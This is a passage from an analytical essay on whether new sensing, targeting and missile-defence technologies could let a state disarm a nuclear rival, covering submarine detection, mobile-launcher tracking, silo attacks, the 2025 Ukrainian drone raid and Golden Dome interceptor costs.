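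Reading a rival's messages would not by itself disarm it. Allied codebreakers helped sink German submarines in the Second World War partly because the submarines often radioed their headquarters. A ballistic missile submarine on patrol listens for orders and almost never transmits, so codebreakers have very little to read. Armed forces can also encrypt messages with secret keys delivered by hand, and quantum computers are much less effective against that kind of encryption.

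Quantum computing fails the retaliation condition and probably the durability condition. The US standards agency published its first encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers in August 2024, so rivals can protect new messages before a large quantum computer exists. Messages an enemy has already recorded would remain exposed. Quantum computing would matter more if one country secretly built a large machine years before others expected it, while a rival was still sending the positions of its mobile launchers over vulnerable links. Even then, the attacker would have to hit the launchers before they moved or fired. Quantum sensors, which might help find submarines, are a separate technology.

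### Molecular nanotechnology and unknown inventions

Molecular nanotechnology is the idea, popularised by the engineer Eric Drexler in 1986, of tiny machines that build things atom by atom. If these machines could also copy themselves, they might quickly meet the condition on numbers, since one machine that doubled every day would become about a billion in 30 days. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were physically impossible, but Drexler disagreed.

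Nobody has built a nanotechnology weapon, so analysts cannot study test flights or compare costs as they can for hypersonic gliders. They can say what the machines would have to do, such as find a submarine and disable it before its crew noticed, but not whether the machines could do it. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, says only that nanotechnology does not affect nuclear deterrence now but could later.

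Inventions that nobody has thought of are even harder to assess. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and less than seven years later an atomic bomb destroyed Hiroshima. A careful survey of emerging weapons in 1937 would probably have missed the atomic bomb, the most important of them.

The possibility of an unknown weapon means that a decisive one can't be ruled out, but it gives little reason to expect one soon. Such a weapon would still have to overcome hidden submarines and an enemy that could respond. Even with the atomic bomb, the United States took years to build large numbers, and by then the Soviet Union had its own.

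### Official surveys and combinations

*The Future of the Battlefield*, a US National Intelligence Council paper accompanying a 2021 survey of global trends, looks ahead to 2040. It treats the ways armed forces combine and use new technologies as at least as important as the technologies themselves. In 1919, it observes, anyone could have predicted that the next great war would involve aircraft, tanks and submarines, but it was hard to predict how each country would use them.

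The council expects future wars to be deadlier but not necessarily more decisive. It cites Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, which crippled the American battleship fleet but made Americans more determined to fight. The paper does not represent official US policy, and it predates most of the recent progress in AI. Tracy and Wright's modelling contradicts the paper's claim that hypersonic missiles have unprecedented speed, but its point about combinations does not depend on that claim.

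Chatham House worries more about combinations of technologies than about any single one. It thinks hypersonic missiles will probably reinforce nuclear deterrence, as quiet submarines did, but that better sensors, accurate non-nuclear weapons, missile defences and cyberattacks could together make striking first a common policy again.

Kroenig describes how cyberattacks and non-nuclear hypersonic missiles might hit an enemy's nuclear forces, and how laser defences might then stop the missiles that survived. He doubts that the United States would use such an advantage to attack Russia or China, since it attacked neither when it was far ahead of both after the Cold War. He may be right about American intentions, but a Chinese or Russian planner could not safely rely on them.

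Each of these combinations depends on finding the targets first, so a shift in advantage from hiding to searching would matter more than any increase in missile speed. The National Intelligence Council thinks such a shift may happen by 2040, and that cheaper sensors and more computing power could make even submarines easier to detect.

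## Finding and destroying an entire nuclear arsenal

A disarming first strike has to hit a rival's silos, submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at almost the same moment, as Winter-Levy stressed to 80,000 Hours. If the attacker sank the submarines one night and struck the silos the next, the rival would have a day to launch the missiles in its silos.

### The odds of hitting everything

Suppose an arsenal has 100 targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, whatever happens to the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

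| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number surviving |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

It also matters which targets survive. An American silo missile carries one warhead, while an American submarine normally carries 80 to 100.

The table's figures hold only if failures are independent, but in practice many have a shared cause, such as a flaw in the guidance software of every missile. Shared causes make both complete success and complete failure more likely. If a single flaw decided whether the whole strike worked, the attacker might have a 99% chance of destroying everything and a 1% chance of destroying nothing. The average number of survivors would still be one, but the chance of complete success would be 99% instead of 37%.

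A real plan would face both kinds of failure. Suppose each attack is 99.9% reliable, but there is a 5% chance that the attacker has misunderstood something basic, such as where the rival hides its launchers, and 20 targets survive as a result. That risk lowers the chance of complete success from 90% to 86% and raises the average number of surviving targets from 0.1 to 1.1. Better weapons could not raise the chance of success above 95%, and testing them one at a time would not reveal the mistake.

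### Listening for submarines

Navies find submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar listens for the noise a submarine makes. It doesn't reveal the listener's position, but a single sensor usually shows only the direction of the noise. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent submarine. Pimpale puts the range of the most powerful sets at perhaps 50 to 100 km. But the submarine can hear the pulse from much farther away and avoid the sonar.

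How far sound carries depends on the water. In the deep ocean, differences in temperature and pressure can trap sound in a layer that carries it for hundreds of miles. In shallow seas it scatters off the bottom and fades much sooner. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reports that background noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. He thinks these swings can shorten detection ranges more than decades of work on making submarines quieter. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) adds that warming oceans will change how sound travels underwater, and therefore how well submarines can hide.

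A Chinese naval study that Stefanick cites estimated how far away American sensors could hear a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, a 250 km-wide passage into the Pacific:

| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

Missile submarines on patrol move slowly, so it would take many sensors to watch even this one strait reliably.

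Stefanick also considers a hypothetical American search for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. His assumptions favour the hunters. Ten attack submarines search in pairs, knowing which fifth of the area each target is in. They detect everything within 10 km, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. At 10 km per hour, each pair needs about 63 days to cover its fifth once.

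If the submarines stayed still, 63 days would be enough to find them all. But a moving submarine can enter water that has already been searched, so the chance of finding it within t days is roughly 1 − e^(−t/63), which is 63% after 63 days and about 95% after 180. The chance of finding all five is 77% after 180 days, but only about 10% after 60. American submarines patrol an area about ten times as large, so finding them would take about ten times as long.

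By the same formula, doubling the sonar's detection range would raise the chance of finding all five submarines within 60 days to about 45%. A tenfold increase in range would give a 95% chance in about a month. The hunters would still have to follow each submarine they found until they were ready to attack all five.

AI could extend the range at which submarines can be detected by picking their faint noises out of the background. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, concludes that AI is the only technology in the debate that can improve detection, and that the gains are incremental. Stefanick thinks the defender may benefit more, because it can train its systems on years of recordings from its own coastal waters.

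The defender can also hunt the attacker's submarines. If its sensors would find an intruding submarine three times as quickly, on average, as the intruder would find its target, the intruder has a 75% chance of being found first. Clark and Walton (2023), in *Fighting into the Bastions*, report that China and Russia have been filling their home waters with sensors, backed by ships and aircraft that can attack intruders or lay mines.

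### American tracking of Soviet submarines

The United States successfully tracked Soviet missile submarines for part of the Cold War. In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles had such short ranges that many of the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain before they could hit the United States. The US Navy laid a network of underwater microphones there, called SOSUS, which gave a submarine's rough position. Aircraft and attack submarines then used that position to find and track it.

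Longer-range missiles later let Soviet submarines stay in "bastions", protected seas close to home. The Americans responded by towing microphone arrays behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, later said of the Soviet submarines that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were." Jeremiah was describing his own fleet's success, but Pimpale and Stefanick, who disagree about the future, both take his claim seriously.

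The United States may also have come close to being able to destroy the Soviet silos. A secret American study in 1983, which Pimpale describes, suggested that, under generous assumptions, the accurate new MX missiles might destroy all 1,398 of them. But the Soviet Union could have launched on warning, and in 1985 it began to deploy intercontinental missiles on trucks.

American success at sea depended on Soviet submarines being noisier and having to use predictable routes. Russia's newest submarines are much quieter. The US Navy had 96 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 but only 50 in 2022, and in a war it would need many of them to protect convoys and attack ships. A retired American naval intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the navy could not count on finding China's missile submarines once a crisis began. Cote (2019) argues that whether submarines are getting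 harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

An attacker could avoid the long search by following a submarine from the moment it leaves port. The defender can respond by sending the submarine past friendly sensors that can detect anything behind it, a practice known in the Cold War as delousing. This works even if the submarine's crew never notice the pursuer.

### Wakes, lasers, magnetism and underwater drones

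A moving submarine stirs up the water, and the disturbance can reach the surface some distance behind it. Radar satellites can sometimes detect these wakes, even at night and through cloud. The signal weakens sharply when the submarine dives deeper or slows down, or when the wind picks up. Stefanick finds no evidence that satellites can reliably detect a slow, deep submarine without producing many false alarms.

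Pimpale agrees that radar works best near the surface and therefore considers it a bigger threat to Russia and China, whose bastions are often shallow. Pimpale suggests that the United States might secretly adapt its Starlink communications satellites to detect submarines with radar, so that neither country would know to take countermeasures. But Stefanick points out that radar could also help the defender, because American attack submarines in shallow water might have to move fast enough to leave visible wakes.

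A laser shone into the sea can detect a submarine from the reflected light. Pimpale puts the current limit at a depth of about 200 metres, and says China is working on a system that could reach 500. Clouds block the light, and they cover 50% to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Pimpale argues that an attacker could wait for a clear day. If the sky over each of five submarines were clear 40% of the time, independently, it would be clear over all five only 1% of the time, which might give an attacker a few days a year. Even then, any object about 10 metres across could look like a submarine.

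Magnetic sensors detect how a submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, typically from about 1 km away. The distortion weakens with the cube of the distance, so detecting it from 6 km, as some people claim new quantum sensors could, would require over 200 times the sensitivity. Such a sensor would also be easier to fool with decoys. In the seminar *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, Sanchez argued that quantum sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances.

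Pimpale is more hopeful about neutrinos, particles that a submarine's reactor emits and that no shielding can stop. Almost all of them pass through any detector too, so detectors tend to be huge, and one leading detector holds 50,000 tons of water. But experimenters recently used a 3 kg target to detect neutrinos from a reactor, and Pimpale suggests that quantum effects might allow far more sensitive devices. Nobody knows whether those effects are physically usable.

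An attacker could lose sight of a submarine briefly and still destroy it. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine 3.6 km away. Half an hour after a sighting, a submarine moving at 10 km per hour could be anywhere within 5 km, and a few such weapons would cover that area. After six hours, the attacker would need about 275.

Underwater drones could provide regular sightings by following submarines, but they run out of fuel. In one Chinese calculation, a large drone with an advanced power source could travel 2,780 km at 9.3 km per hour, which would take about 12 days. A submarine can stay on patrol for months, so drones would have to take over from one another wherever it went. Stefanick assumes that a drone can call a replacement from 10 km away. Spacing drones 10 km apart across 10 million square kilometres of ocean would take about 100,000 drones,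 plus many more in transit or under repair.

That number depends heavily on how far the drones can communicate. If they could communicate secretly over 50 km, about 4,000 would be enough. Stefanick thinks that communicating over even 10 km would require a sound loud enough for the submarine to hear. Pimpale suggests small nuclear power sources so that one drone could follow a submarine for much longer, but Stefanick expects a drone with a quiet reactor to cost nearly as much as an attack submarine.

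Stefanick concludes that missile submarines will probably remain able to retaliate for at least 20 years. In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) are much less confident and warn that it may be impossible to counter new methods of detection. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that drones will always adapt faster than crewed submarines.

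Stefanick and Pimpale disagree partly about how evenly technology will advance. Stefanick expects the United States, China and Russia to improve their sensors at roughly the same pace. Pimpale imagines one country far ahead in AI, able to build a surveillance system in two to four years while its rival needs five to seven years to field a new submarine. But the rival could deploy decoys much sooner than a new submarine. Russia has shown a design for a decoy called Surrogat, an underwater drone that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of over 1,400 km.

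### Tracking mobile launchers

Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are large trucks on land. Radar satellites can already detect moving vehicles of that size, and Pimpale says the satellites pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. Starting in 2028, the United States plans to launch satellites meant to watch continuously.

A launcher can move after a satellite last detects it and before a weapon arrives. At 60 km per hour, it could be up to 30 km away after half an hour. The table is based on the assumptions that the launcher can drive in any direction and that one nuclear warhead disables any launcher within 3 km. It does not account for overlap between explosions.

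| Time from last sighting to impact | Area the launcher could be in | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 11,300 km² | 400 |
| 30 minutes | 2,800 km² | 100 |
| 10 minutes | 310 km² | 11 |
| 2 minutes | 13 km² | 1 |

Mobile launchers need suitable roads, so an attacker could often use fewer warheads than if the launchers could drive in any direction. Continuous surveillance still wouldn't remove the delay between locating a launcher and hitting it, because an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. The attacker would need a weapon that is already close or can change course in flight.

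Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, modelled how well a proposed American system of radar satellites could follow China's DF-31 launchers. He doubted that it could track them persistently if China took fairly simple countermeasures. But the United States had so many warheads that the launchers still weren't guaranteed to survive. Satellites have since become much cheaper and more numerous, which helps the attacker, but the United States would now also need warheads for many more Chinese silos. According to a grant application that the Stanton Foundation published as its *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, nobody had yet fully described how different kinds of sensor could work together to track launchers in all conditions.

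Crews can drive between shelters when no satellite is overhead, but this becomes impractical once coverage is nearly continuous. They can also hide in mountain valleys that radar cannot reach, or jam the radar. Metal mesh over a road blocks radar, and a layer of fabric blocks cameras. Pimpale thinks a country could build tunnels from these materials within months, so an attacker would do best to build its tracking system in secret.

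The attacker could respond by using satellite lasers to detect exhaust leaking through the mesh. The defender could then seal and ventilate the tunnels, or use electric launchers in them. Pimpale observes that this would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one, much like the MX missile shelters that the United States considered and abandoned. Forcing the defender to spend more would be a success for the attacker, but it would not disarm the defender.

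Decoys have worked before. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missiles, and a US Air Force survey afterwards found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed a single launcher. Some of the targets the aircraft hit were decoys or ordinary trucks. Sensors are far better now, but Iraq was a much weaker opponent than Russia or China.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing spending on finding mobile missile launchers. It warned that this could cause an arms race, because a country can offset better tracking by building more nuclear weapons.

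### Silos

Satellites can find silos easily, so attacking them is mainly a question of accuracy and numbers. Lieber and Press's estimate that one submarine-launched warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a silo makes it possible to work out how many warheads an attack on China's roughly 320 new silo launchers would take:

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Average silos surviving | Chance of destroying all 320 |
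|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 640 | 13 | Almost zero |
| 3 | 960 | 2.6 | 8% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 0.5 | 60% |

The United States has about 1,770 deployed warheads, so firing four at each silo would use almost three-quarters of them before it attacked anything else. The table also treats each warhead as independent, but one explosion could destroy or deflect the next warhead heading for the same silo.

In 2006, Lieber and Press counted 799 targets that the United States would have to hit to disarm Russia, and allotted 2,890 warheads to them, well over the number the United States now deploys. More accurate weapons would reduce the number needed, but the United States would also have to keep enough in reserve to deter China.

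More accurate missiles can also use smaller warheads. The distance at which a blast can crush a silo grows with the cube root of the warhead's power, so halving the miss distance allows a warhead one-eighth as powerful. According to Lieber and Press, whose figures Pimpale uses, a missile that lands within 50 metres of its target half the time could destroy a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead. At 10 to 15 metres, a 0.3-kiloton warhead, about a fiftieth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, would be enough.

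Smaller warheads could make an attack less horrifying to the leaders considering it. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions at American silos would kill 100,000 to 200,000 people immediately and between 2.2 and 14.9 million through fallout. Pimpale thinks 0.3-kiloton warheads might reduce the total to tens of thousands. Warheads that small would have to land very close to a silo to destroy it, and no country is known to have an intercontinental missile accurate enough. Bomber bases and submarine ports are also often much closer to cities than silos are.

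### The June 2025 attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russia's nuclear bombers with small drones. The Ukrainian security service had smuggled the drones into Russia and hidden them in wooden cabins on trucks. They took off near their targets and struck aircraft at several air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine said 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

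The attack evaded Russia's early-warning system because there was no missile launch for satellites to detect. It took about 18 months to prepare, and the drones meant for one more base never took off because their truck caught fire. That was a minor setback for a raid meant to destroy some bombers, but missing one base in a disarming strike could have been a disaster.

Russia's silos, mobile launchers and submarines, which carry most of its warheads, were undamaged. The small explosives that wrecked parked aircraft could not have broken open a silo. Similar drones might damage mobile launchers caught in the open, but hiding enough drones near every garrison would make discovery much more likely. Pimpale makes the same objection to smuggling nuclear weapons into a rival's country.

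### A surprise attack in peacetime

Pimpale argues that attacking without warning in peacetime would remove much of the difficulty. Silos do not move, most bombers are at their airfields and most submarines are in port. Russian and Chinese mobile launchers are in their garrisons, so the attacker would not need to track them. It would only have to find the few submarines at sea.

The attacker would also have to strike before the rival could fire. Submarines near the rival's coast could launch missiles on low, flat paths, which Pimpale estimates would reach targets up to 3,000 km inland within 10 minutes. Lieber and Press thought Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand what was happening and respond. But warheads are usually less accurate on these paths, and destroying silos requires the most accuracy.

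Attacking in peacetime would help more against some countries than others. China would be especially exposed, because it stores most of its warheads apart from their launchers. The United States normally has eight or nine missile submarines at sea. Even with a 90% chance of destroying each of eight, an attacker would have only a 43% chance of destroying them all. Russia is also a harder target than Pimpale's scenario implies, because its mobile launchers regularly go out on patrol, according to its Defence Ministry.

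Preparations could give the attack away. Lieber and Press suggested that the United States could put extra submarines in place by keeping some at sea past their scheduled return while others left port on time. But bringing many submarines close to an enemy's coast makes the enemy more likely to find one. Satellites might also detect bombers being prepared. In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence ran a large operation to look for signs of this kind of attack.

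Pimpale considers coordination the biggest uncertainty. Submarine crews, missile crews and anyone interfering with the rival's communications would have to prepare for months without a leak. If the rival became suspicious, it could send its launchers into the countryside and more submarines to sea within days. The attacker would then have to track them all. Pimpale's plan allows the attack to miss some weapons and relies on missile defence to stop them.

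### Whether tracking is too hard to compute

Geist doubts that more sensors and computing power would let an attacker see everything. He traces this hope from SAGE, the American air-defence computer network of the 1950s, to predictions after the Gulf War that commanders would soon have near-complete knowledge of the battlefield. Enemies have continued to hide by moving, using complicated terrain and making their forces hard to identify. Geist also argues that combining data from many sensors may be computationally intractable, meaning the work grows too quickly for any computer to keep up.

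To track ten similar trucks by satellite, for example, a computer has to match each truck in a new image to one in the previous image. There are about 3.6 million ways to match the trucks across two images, and about 10^26 possible histories across five. Efficient methods exist for finding the best match between two images. For three or more, the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method always finds the best answer without the amount of computation exploding as the number of trucks grows.

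But this is the worst case, and many real cases are much easier. If satellites look often enough, each truck moves only a short way between images, so most matches can be ruled out. Suppose there is one similar truck for every 10 square kilometres. A launcher moving at 60 km per hour could be confused with about 280 other trucks after a 30-minute gap. After one minute the average is 0.3, and after ten seconds it is less than 0.01. A dense satellite constellation like the one Pimpale proposes would therefore remove most of the difficulty on open roads, and an approximate method would probably track launchers there very well.

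Missing information is a more serious obstacle than limited computing power. If a launcher and a decoy enter a tunnel and two identical trucks come out, no computer can tell which is which from the images. Stefanick reports a similar limit for submarines, where a tracking program can lose its target once false alarms become too frequent, even with unlimited computing power.

An attacker with enough weapons could hit both trucks, so decoys would force it to use more weapons but might not defeat the attack. But if each of 100 launchers had nine convincing decoys, the attacker would have 1,000 targets. AI may also make decoys more convincing. Geist and his colleague Marjory Blumenthal suggested in 2019 that deception could be AI's most important military use. Stefanick expects AI to help less at sea, where playing a recording of a submarine already works well.

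Worst-case intractability doesn't rule out tracking mobile launchers well enough to destroy most of them, and it matters little for launchers caught in their garrisons. But good average performance isn't enough for a disarming strike. A system that correctly tracked each of 100 launchers 95% of the time would be missing five on average, and it would track all 100 at once only 0.6% of the time if its errors were independent. The attacker could test the system's accuracy on its own trucks, but it would have no reliable way to check how many of the rival's launchers had gone undetected.

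## Stopping retaliation with missile defence or attacks on command

An attacker that cannot find all of its rival's nuclear weapons in time could avoid retaliation by shooting down the missiles it missed, or by preventing the rival from ordering their launch. Neither method on its own is reliable enough to disarm a major nuclear power. They would mainly be useful for stopping the weapons that survived a first strike, once that strike had destroyed most of the arsenal.

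### Intercepting a missile in flight

An intercontinental missile takes about 40 minutes to fly from North Korea to Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes (the boost phase). The warhead then coasts through space for most of the flight (the midcourse phase) and falls through the atmosphere in about a minute (the terminal phase). The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examines the problems of intercepting a missile in each phase.

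During the boost phase, a missile is large and bright and has not yet released any decoys, but it is hard to reach in time. An interceptor based on land, a ship or an aircraft usually has to launch within about 500 km of the point where it will hit the missile, and less than a minute after sensors detect the missile. China's new silo fields are much farther than that from any sea, so a boost-phase defence against them would probably need interceptors in orbit.

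The midcourse phase gives the defender more time, perhaps enough for a second attempt at interception. But there is no air in space to slow light objects, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. The attacker can release many such balloons, or hide the warhead inside one so that they all look alike. The interceptor's own sensor detects these objects only as points of light until a few seconds before impact. A nuclear explosion in space could also block the defender's radars. A one-megaton explosion at a height of 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km across, and many radars could not track objects behind it.

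In the terminal phase, air resistance strips away light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors must therefore be based close to the target, and each battery can protect only one city or base. A country would need 500 interceptors to defend 50 cities with ten each, but a rival could get through by aiming 11 warheads at one city.

Israel's success against Iranian missiles is a poor guide to whether missile defence could stop nuclear retaliation by a great power. Intercontinental warheads are harder to intercept because they travel at more than 7 km per second, compared with roughly 3 km per second for missiles with a range of about 1,000 km. Israel could also tolerate the missiles that got through because they carried conventional rather than nuclear explosives.

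### What 44 interceptors can stop

Only one system now defends the American mainland against intercontinental missiles. It has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California, all designed to hit warheads in midcourse. The American Physical Society counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999, a success rate of 55%, which Pimpale also uses.

If each interceptor has an independent 55% chance of stopping a warhead, four fired at the same warhead will all fail about 4% of the time (0.45^4). At four per warhead, 44 interceptors can cover 11 warheads, with about a 63% chance of stopping all 11.

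Twenty tests are too few to establish the success rate precisely. Eleven hits are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 77%, which would make the chance of four misses from 21% to 0.3%. The tests were also easier than a war would be. Only two used targets with the range of an intercontinental missile, and in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. But the record includes older interceptors, and newer ones may do better.

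The assumption that interceptors fail independently is more doubtful than the 55% figure. Extra shots don't help if every interceptor has the same design flaw, or if none can distinguish the warhead from a balloon. A single missile that released ten convincing decoys with its warhead would present 11 objects, enough to use up the entire American stock of interceptors.

### Why orbital interceptors have to be so numerous

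Like orbital weapons aimed at the ground, orbital interceptors spend most of their time out of range, so the defender needs enough of them to always have one in range. The American Physical Society estimates how many the United States would need against two types of North Korean missile, the liquid-fuelled Hwasong-15 and the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18, which burns out much sooner.

| | Hwasong-15 | Hwasong-18 |
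|---|---|---|
| Engine burn time | 289 seconds | About 170 seconds |
| Earliest time to fire an interceptor | 65 seconds after launch | 45 seconds after launch |
| Latest useful interception | 285 seconds after launch | 165 seconds after launch |
| Interceptors needed for one missile | 400 | 1,600 |
| The same, with 30 seconds to decide | 500 | 3,600 |
| Interceptors needed for ten launched together | 4,000 | 16,000 |
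| The same, with 30 seconds to decide | 5,500 | 36,000 |

A small change in a missile's burn time greatly changes the number of interceptors needed to stop it. An interceptor fired automatically has 220 seconds to reach a Hwasong-15 but only 120 seconds to reach a Hwasong-18. It spends about 40 seconds accelerating to its full speed of 4 km per second, so it can travel about twice as far in 220 seconds as in 120. Doubling the range quadruples the area an interceptor can cover, so stopping one Hwasong-18 requires four times as many interceptors as stopping one Hwasong-15.

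These figures assume that one interceptor is fired at each missile, that every interceptor works, and that Alaska and some northern cities are left undefended. Stopping ten missiles launched together would take about ten times as many interceptors, because each can destroy only one missile. If the launches are more than about 200 seconds apart, other satellites have time to move into range.

*Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) uses a simpler model to estimate how many interceptors a defence against China's silo fields would need. Even under the most favourable assumptions, it would need several thousand, and under less favourable ones it would need tens of thousands. The model favours the defender by leaving out the time interceptors take to reach full speed. At the low altitudes involved, satellites last about five years, so the defender would have to replace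 about a fifth of them every year.

A rival could increase the number of interceptors needed by building missiles that burn out faster. Stein and colleagues calculate that covering four missiles with a burn time of 100 seconds would take more than 5,000 interceptors, even if the defender fired within 30 seconds of launch. Such missiles would carry a lighter load, so the rival would give up some warheads.

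### Golden Dome in 2026

In January 2025, President Trump ordered a shield against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. But General Michael Guetlein, who runs the resulting programme, Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that it would first defend against a surprise attack on the country's leaders or an attack by a "rogue nation" (Arms Control Association, *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks*, 2026). This first stage, due by 2028, mostly connects systems the armed forces already have. A second stage, due by 2035, would add new sensors and directed-energy weapons such as lasers.

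Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The figures differ so much partly because they are for different systems. The Pentagon would not brief the CBO on its design, so the CBO priced a hypothetical system that would do everything in Trump's order.

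The CBO's version of Golden Dome has one layer of interceptors in space, two on the ground that each cover a wide area, and a fourth made up of regional sites. The space layer would have 7,800 interceptors and could engage only ten missiles at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* prices each armed satellite at $22 million and the whole layer at $743 billion over 20 years.

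That is fewer than half the interceptors the physicists thought necessary against ten Hwasong-18s. Stein and colleagues infer that the CBO assumed a delay of only about 15 seconds between a missile's launch and the decision to fire. That would leave a person almost no time to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch by mistake. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) reports that the CBO still warned that its system would not be impenetrable, particularly against a large attack by a country such as Russia or China.

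The space interceptors have so far undergone only ground tests, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027. Guetlein announced in August that 12 contractors had passed the first milestone, which covered spacecraft propulsion and the movement of data from sensors to interceptors. The Pentagon later dropped several of these companies from parts of the competition because they had performed too poorly on the milestone, so it cannot have been demanding. CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports* says that SpaceX was dropped from the software contest but is still competing to build hardware.

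Funding for Golden Dome is also uncertain. Congress had provided about $22.9 billion by April 2026, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Trump asked for $18 billion more, but the Senate majority leader indicated in September that Congress was unlikely to provide it.

China may be ahead in testing. In October 2026, the Chinese satellite Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people quoted in The Korea Times' *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). This is the first publicly known attempt of its kind, and it is not known whether the projectile hit. Even a hit would be little evidence that China could build thousands of interceptors and make them work together.

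Orbital interceptors would also make powerful anti-satellite weapons. The American Physical Society thinks they could reach every satellite, including those in the high orbits that countries use for missile warning. A country planning a first strike could therefore use some of its interceptors to blind the rival beforehand and others to stop the missiles that survived its strike.

### The cost-exchange ratio

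The cost-exchange ratio is the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. In Pimpale's example, a new missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the ratio is 10 to 1 against the defence. A rival can overwhelm the defence by building more missiles, unless the defender is willing to spend ten times as much.

Actual cost ratios have been at least as bad. Existing American interceptors cost about $70 million each, so firing four at a warhead costs $280 million. The American Physical Society estimates that North Korea could add a missile to a salvo for about $20 million, which makes the ratio 14 to 1 even without decoys. For orbital interceptors, the society estimates a ratio of about 1,000 to 1. The CBO's figures imply a similar ratio, since buying 7,800 satellites once would cost $172 billion, or about $17 billion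 for each of the ten missiles they could engage. That is 860 times the price of a $20 million missile.

The $20 million figure is probably too low for a new weapon, because it is based on the Minuteman III, an American missile that entered service in 1970. If the missile, warhead and silo together cost $200 million, the CBO's ratio would still be 86 to 1.

Cheaper satellites would help the defender more. The physicists assumed that hardware and launch together cost at least $32 million per tonne, while the Starlink communications network was expected to cost about $3 million per tonne. At Starlink's price, the ratio would fall below 100 to 1, though a weapon that must work the first time would probably cost more to build and test than a communications satellite. Pimpale expects AI to reverse the ratio by making interceptors far cheaper, but a country that puts them in orbit also has to pay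 for those out of range when the missiles launch.

Even if missile defence costs more than the missiles it is meant to stop, it may still be possible against a small arsenal. The United States could afford to spend many times as much as North Korea, but not many times as much as China, which also has a huge economy.

### A weak shield after a first strike

A first strike changes these calculations because missile defence then has to stop only the missiles that survive. If China launched a missile from each of its roughly 320 new silo launchers, and the missiles burned for as long as a Hwasong-18, the physicists' estimate of 1,600 interceptors per missile would give the following totals.

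| Situation | Missiles launched | Interceptors, fired automatically | Interceptors, with 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| No first strike | 320 | 512,000 | 1,152,000 |
| After a strike with two warheads per silo | 13 | 21,000 | 47,000 |
| After a strike with three warheads per silo | 3 | 5,000 | 11,000 |

The first row is somewhat too high because it treats three separate silo fields as one. Pimpale's hypothetical constellation of about 100,000 interceptors could take one shot at each of about 60 missiles launched together, or 28 if a person had 30 seconds to decide.

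Striking first also improves the attacker's cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, intercepting each extra $1 million missile costs $10 million. Suppose the attacker first fires two $1 million warheads at the missile's silo, each with an 80% chance of destroying it. The missile then has a 4% chance of surviving, so the attacker needs only $0.4 million of interceptors on average. This reduces the total cost of stopping the missile from $10 million to $2.4 million. The rival still spends less than the attacker, but a much richer attacker might accept that ratio.

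This works only for weapons the attacker can find, and submarines are the most likely to survive. A Chinese missile submarine carries 12 missiles. Even if each had only one warhead, the existing American system could cover just 11 of them with four shots each. If all 12 missiles launched within about three minutes and burned for as long as a Hwasong-18, the United States would need about 19,000 interceptors in orbit to stop them, or 43,000 if it allowed time to decide whether to fire.

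### Getting past the shield

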